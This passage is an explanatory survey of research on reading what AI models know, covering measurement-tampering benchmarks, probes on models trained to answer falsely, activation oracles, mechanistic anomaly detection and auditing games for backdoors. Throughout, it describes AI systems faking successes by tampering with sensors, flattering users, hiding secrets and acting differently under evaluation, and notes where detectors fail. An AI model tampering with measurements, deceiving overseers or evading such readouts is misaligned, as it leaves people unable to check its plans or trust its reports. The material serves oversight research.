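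Several groups have tested whether training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones, with mixed results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, and some models ended up worse than before.

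The training method may explain part of this. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy planning problems improved results on hard ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative.

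These experiments test how well models generalise to questions that are hard for the models, but the vault owner's question about the diamond may be easy for the predictor and hard only for the people checking its answer. Kordi and colleagues found that, in most of their benchmarks, what people consider difficult has little to do with what models find difficult. A model's performance on questions that are hard for it may therefore not show whether it will answer honestly about the diamond or simulate the owner.

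*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her problem by including cues other than the truth that models could follow. It tested Llama 3.1 models, using methods that learn from easy questions and methods that use no labels. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two, while the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

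The methods' confidence was not a good warning sign either. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with statements of political values, which have no agreed right answer, confidence was about as high on the political statements as on the maths.

One result was much more encouraging. The team trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the larger of two models, it scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time (guessing would give 50%), so something it had learned from comparing numbers carried over to a very different subject. With the smaller model, the figure was only 67%.

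The researchers could see which methods had failed because they had the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the right answers, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to handle bad feedback by telling the model how good the feedback is. During training, each prompt includes a description of the evaluator. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training, in the hope that the model will answer as that evaluator would want. Harris and colleagues present this as a way to draw out knowledge that a model has but does not normally report.

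In one experiment, a model saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. A label showed the evaluator's "suggestibility", from 33% to 100%. Calling a wrong answer wrong earned 1 point, while calling a wrong answer right earned from 0.5 points at the lowest label to 1.5 at the highest. Flattery and honesty about wrong answers earned the same on average across the labels, so a model that could not see the label would have scored no better by being honest. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, which the model had never seen.

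Models trained without labels had a false agreement rate of 47.9% and an accuracy of 51.5%. For models trained with labels, the figures were 21.6% and 73.8%. The accuracy figures suggest that the false agreement rates are shares of all the sums. About half the sums came with a wrong answer, so the models trained without labels were accepting nearly every one. Training with randomly assigned labels did not help. The average for the new method combines two different outcomes. In six of its nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it went on agreeing with users.

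In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing. The labels raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% it had scored before any of this training.

The sums are easier than the electricity company's problem because the model had already trained with fairly strict evaluators, those with labels below about 67%, under which honesty earned more reward. It only had to extend the pattern. The researchers could provide those evaluators because they knew the answer to every sum. They also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it under a 17% label, which they had likewise held out of training.

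The company could state at the top of its prompts that the evaluator knows the true condition of every transformer, but it has no such evaluator to train with. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might discount a description of the evaluator that it finds implausible. If one run in three failed, as happened in their work, the company would need to identify the successful runs without correct answers about hidden harm to test them against.

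## How well present methods read what a model knows

The electricity company cannot tell from its AI's answers whether training has made the AI honest. The company can instead try to read what the AI knows from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and gives a score for a question such as "is this statement true?"

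The company would act on the reading without being able to check it, so a probe that usually works is not enough. It would have good reason to trust a readout that met four conditions:

1. The readout follows what the model represents, even where a person looking at the same evidence would conclude something else.
2. It still works on cases unlike those people used to build it.
3. It keeps working when training or search rewards whatever gets past it.
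4. People know how often it misses a real harm and how often it raises a false alarm.

If the company rejects every plan that the readout flags and keeps searching until one passes, it can accidentally select a plan whose problems the readout misses, just as it can with sensors.

### Telling genuine successes from faked ones

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the diamond story into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. One block of code acts for a protector and another for a robber. Three checks then report the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one faked success, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass. The robber's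 code removes the diamond, and all three checks still pass.

The team built four data sets with this structure:

| Data set | What the method must judge | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Is a diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Code from 29 simple templates, which never pass a check once the diamond is gone |
| Stories | Will the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Very simple stories in plain English |
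| Text properties | Does a passage meet a condition that would trigger three changes to it? | Whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Passages with a restricted set of conditions |
| Programs | Does a function do what its description asks? | Five to ten tests | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In trusted cases the measurements always match the truth. In untrusted cases they sometimes don't, and the methods get no true labels there. An owner who understands simple plans but not complicated ones is in a similar position. The diamond training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were faked successes.

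A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen faked one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. To set a ceiling for comparison, the team trained a probe on the true labels, which were not available to the methods.

Every probing method starts from a language model trained to predict the measurements. The most successful one uses examples of failed tampering. When some checks pass and others fail, something has probably interfered with them, so the team trained a probe to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases in which every check passed, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering.

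The team tried several other ideas:

- A "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that faked successes will look stranger to it than genuine ones.
- Another method removes from the activations the direction that indicates whether all the checks pass, and then trains a probe on the trusted cases.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It trains the overall verdict on every case except the untrusted ones that pass all the checks, so that the verdict is less likely to depend on signs of successful tampering.

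None of these methods needs anyone to carry out the plan first, so an owner could use them before acting.

On the diamonds, the probe trained on failed tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Scores were similar on kinds of action left out of training. The team also set a pass mark without true labels, by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves. They aimed to let through 5% of the faked successes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. This is a good sign for anyone who needs a known error rate, although the team warns that real data may not divide so neatly into two groups.

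The stories are a better guide for the electricity company, because judging them is the closest of the four tasks to judging a plan. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect. The three main probing methods did better than simple baselines but came nowhere near that ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some probes trained only on the simple, trusted stories did worse than guessing, because what they had learned was misleading in the complicated ones. According to the paper's discussion section, some methods almost matched the ceiling on both diamonds and stories, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of the results.

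The best probe beat the baselines on text properties but fell well short of the ceiling, and no method beat the baselines on programs. The models also predicted the measurements less well in these two sets, scoring 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for diamonds and stories, so there may have been less knowledge to read. Failed tampering also leaves no strong evidence in these two sets, and the best method relies on such evidence.

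The best probe had a more basic weakness. It stopped working when the team added a note to each story about whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. It had probably learned to detect "the auditor will find evidence of tampering" instead of "there is tampering", and these differ whenever the tampering succeeds. Training a whole model on the same task worked much better than training only a probe, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

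Even if a detector scored 0.93, the vault's owner shouldn't trust a plan just because it passed. Suppose she applies such a detector to the 110 plans with good footage, of which 100 tamper with the camera. If honest and tampering plans both have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a pass mark that lets through 5 of the tampering plans will reject about a third of the 10 honest ones. She is left with about 7 honest plans and 5 tampering ones, so the chance of a bad plan falls substantially, from 91% to 43%.

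Those figures also assume that nothing is trying to evade the detector, because the team used fixed examples and did not search for tampering that the probes would miss. The best probe also needs failed tampering attempts to learn from, and an AI trained to produce good measurements would tend to produce few of them. The team suggests that people could stage some, since partial tampering is easier to stage than tampering that fools every sensor.

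### Whether a prediction came about for the usual reason

Another approach avoids having to find a signal for "tampering" inside the model. In mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center described in 2022, people flag a prediction if the model reached it for a different reason than in trusted cases. For the vault, it would work like this:

1. The owner collects cases in which the model predicts a diamond on camera and she is confident the diamond is there.
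2. An algorithm finds an explanation of how the model's computation produces that prediction across these cases.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on camera under a new plan, the algorithm tests whether the same explanation still applies. If it doesn't, the owner treats the plan as suspect.

Suppose the model tracks the world in terms of light and atoms. In those terms, the camera's image of the diamond usually stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails if someone puts a picture in front of the lens, because the camera no longer receives that light. It would fail even if someone swapped the diamond for a replica that matched it atom for atom. The atoms of an undisturbed diamond stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas the swap is a very large disturbance engineered to leave the same arrangement behind.

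The Center expresses the problem with a function f, which could be how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. On trusted data, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new case x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary on trusted data, and how much comes from something new. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead. A grid plan for a record heatwave is an unusual input, but the model may process it in the normal way. A plan that looks routine may succeed for an entirely new reason.

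In 2022 the Center was still working on three things the proposal needs: a precise definition of an explanation, a way to work out how much of a particular prediction an explanation accounts for, and an algorithm for finding explanations in real models. The definition has to be looser than that of a mathematical proof, because nobody expects to prove much about a large network. The Center said it did not yet have an adequate definition, and that there was a good chance finding the explanations would turn out to be impossible.

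Even if it worked, it might raise too many alarms for the electricity company. The company wants an AI partly because it may discover new ways to keep the lights on. A plan that really keeps the lights on, but by a new mechanism, would also fail the test, and the company would have to investigate it or give it up. That may be acceptable for a vault, where the diamond normally stays put for one simple reason, but it would be a serious drawback for a grid.

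### Probes on models that answer falsely

A simpler test is whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that has learned to give the wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but makes a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for example, a prompt that mentions Bob makes the model accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

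The main test resembles the company's problem. The team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's, on which the model's own answers were unreliable. They measured the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor was the score of a probe trained to copy Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Averaged over models and subjects, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

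Probes on middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched whatever the model was about to output. The team chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on trusted questions as it did at the best layer. This rule doesn't require the answers to the untrusted questions.

The results also varied by subject. Excluding two subjects whose floor and ceiling were too close to compare, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. A company that had tested its probe on geography would have trusted it far too much on science.

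Some methods try to work with almost no labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as coherent beliefs should. It rarely followed the model's false answers, but it recovered only 54% of the gap on average. It recovered 15% when the team trained it on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones. In one model, it recovered 67% with one phrasing of the questions and roughly nothing with many phrasings.

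Mallen and colleagues also built a crude anomaly detector. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and flagged cases far outside it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, despite being fitted without any false answers. It detects unusual readings rather than different explanations, so it is much less ambitious than the Center's proposal. Still, the result suggests that a model can process a question differently when it is going to answer falsely.

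These experiments are good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output contradicts. They are weaker evidence about whether a probe would still track the model's knowledge on questions people can't answer. People know the answer to every question in the experiments, so a probe that tracked what people believe would score as well as one that tracked the truth.

The truth behind the false answers may also have been unusually easy to recover. The team trained the models to give these answers by slightly adjusting their weights, which probably left most of the original knowledge in place. When the team retrained all the weights, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%. The truth might be even harder to recover from a model that had learned its knowledge and its misleading answers together over a long period of training.

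### Asking one model about another's activations

A probe can be used to answer only one question, which someone has to think of beforehand. The company would like to ask follow-up questions and, ideally, to ask what harms the model expects without having to list possible harms first.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. However, OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had decreased, meaning that people were less able to detect what the model was doing from signs such as its written reasoning. If monitorability can change from one model to the next, the company would have to check for each new model how far it could rely on the written reasoning.

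Activation oracles combine the flexibility of written language with direct access to activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions in ordinary English about activations. The user inserts activations from the model under study at marked places in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle's training had three parts:

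- Some questions were about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt.
- Others asked for a yes or no about a piece of text, for instance whether a review was positive.
- The rest asked the oracle to predict the words that came just before or after the passage that had produced the activations.

The training used about a million examples, none from a model trained to keep a secret. The team then tried the oracles on models that did keep secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes one such kind, trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In that paper's early demonstration, both ordinary prompting and tools for inspecting the model's internals could recover the word.

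Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models of this kind, each with its own word. Their oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. This is progress, especially since the oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used pipelines tuned to each task. Still, an oracle that gets a secret word wrong about four times in five is a poor basis for approving a plan. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, prompting the model in a clever way worked better than the oracle.

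The oracles often guess wrongly, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they usually answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes a later test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. The researchers who ran it attributed this partly to the lack of calibration training, which they think can be fixed. Others have asked an oracle the same question several times and kept only the answers that agreed often enough. This removes some random errors but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

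An oracle may also answer without reading the model's knowledge. It can sometimes reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Suppose the company asks whether its grid plan will age the transformers. The company can't tell from the answer whether the oracle is reporting what the AI worked out or has reconstructed the plan and assessed it independently. In the second case, the company could have got such an assessment by giving the plan to any other language model.

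To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then took activations from prompts that contained only a person's name, so the answers were not in the text. For the three models whose weights are public, the oracles' accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The oracles were therefore reading some of what the models had learned, but they missed most of it. The models themselves may explain some of the errors, because they answered open questions about these people well but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

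An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret, because the concept may be present in the activations even if the oracle cannot put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and studies oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. If the company's oracle had a blind spot for overheating, it could still answer questions about fuel, weather and staffing well, so good results on those subjects would not reveal that it missed the one harm that mattered.

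Researchers are also starting to ask oracles how a model sees its own situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a purpose-built model believes it is being tested or is in real use. A reliable answer would help address the problem that a model may behave differently in trials. The question appears in both orders, "evaluation or deployment" and "deployment or evaluation", because an oracle may favour whichever option it read last.

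*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an outside reader. The proposal rests partly on findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can. The persona would have direct access to the model's internal state, but it would still have to learn from examples what a good report looks like. If people wrote or graded those examples, the persona could learn to report what they expected to hear.

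### Testing a readout where nobody knows the answer

All these scores come from cases where somebody knew the truth. Redwood's team could count faked successes because they had written the programs, and Karvonen and colleagues could grade the oracle's guesses because they had the list of secret words. The company wants a reading about its transformers because nobody knows what the plan will do to them, so it has no known answer to check the reading against.

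A readout may follow the verdict humans are expected to give rather than what the model knows. Friedl and colleagues showed that trained answers can do this. If a readout does too, its scores on cases with known answers are no guide to its accuracy on other cases.

Researchers can get around part of this problem by training a fact into a model, or hiding a fault in a simulated grid, and asking someone to find it with a readout. The researchers know the answer, but a person who saw only the model's inputs and outputs would not. This tests whether the readout follows the model or only matches what such a person would conclude.

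Tests with planted secrets are weaker evidence of how well a method reads knowledge that a model acquired on its own. Researchers usually plant a secret through brief extra training on one subject, which can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations. To make the trace less obvious, Karvonen and colleagues used models whose extra training included a large share of ordinary conversation. They still describe their tests as simplified and narrow, because real training changes a model in far more ways at once. Researchers also can plant only secrets that people have thought of.

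A test can also be less reliable when the researcher knows the right answers, because she may keep adjusting a method until it scores well without noticing that some of the improvement is luck. If she tries 20 versions of a readout on 20 yes-or-no secrets, and every version is only guessing, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 34%, and she would be tempted to publish that version.

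Even careful work involves some of this selection. The Redwood team used the true labels on untrusted cases to choose which techniques to present in the main part of their paper. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported results for the better one, though they chose it using a separate set of prompts.

A stricter test withholds the facts from the people who build the readout. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another team tries to find it. The Alignment Research Center suggested a harder version for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The defenders must commit to a detection method before the attackers choose how to insert the backdoor. If the defenders won reliably, the Center would count that as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish different mechanisms inside a model.

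Withholding the facts keeps developers from tuning a method to the answers. It also gives attackers a reason to look for weaknesses, which fixed data sets don't. This kind of test would be the best way for the company to estimate an error rate. If an outside team planted 300 faults of a given kind and the readout found every one, the company could be 95% confident that the readout misses no more than about 1% of such faults.

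Causal interventions, by contrast, don't require anyone to know the truth about the case at hand. Researchers change the supposed signal inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as it should. If a signal in the predictor means "the transformers are ageing", strengthening it should make the predictor forecast worse oil tests in later years. If the forecasts don't change, the probe has probably found something that merely accompanies ageing in the training data. Mallen and colleagues found that directions obtained by simply subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones influenced the models' outputs far more than directions from two more sophisticated kinds of probe.

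An intervention can show that the model uses a signal, but it is less good at showing what the signal means. In the SmartVault, a signal for "the diamond is there" and one for "viewers will see a diamond" would both affect the forecast footage. The owner could tell them apart if the predictor also forecast something that depends on the diamond and not on the viewers, such as what a jeweller will find on a visit next week. She would strengthen the signal and see whether that forecast changed. For many hidden side effects, nobody has recorded anything like the jeweller's findings, so the predictor has never learned to forecast it. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that the question-and-answer format of their oracles gives up the ability to trace an answer to a mechanism and test it by intervention.

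A readout that fails some of these tests may still be worth having. Mallen and colleagues point out that it can help even if it is no more accurate than the people and models already checking a plan, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the company's engineers miss 10% of serious harms and a readout misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of harms get past both. If the readout misses every harm that the engineers miss, 10% still get through. The benchmark paper describes a worse possibility, in which the detector tends to fail just when an AI is attempting something catastrophic. To find out how far the misses overlap, the company would need a collection of harms that its engineers overlooked and someone else later found.
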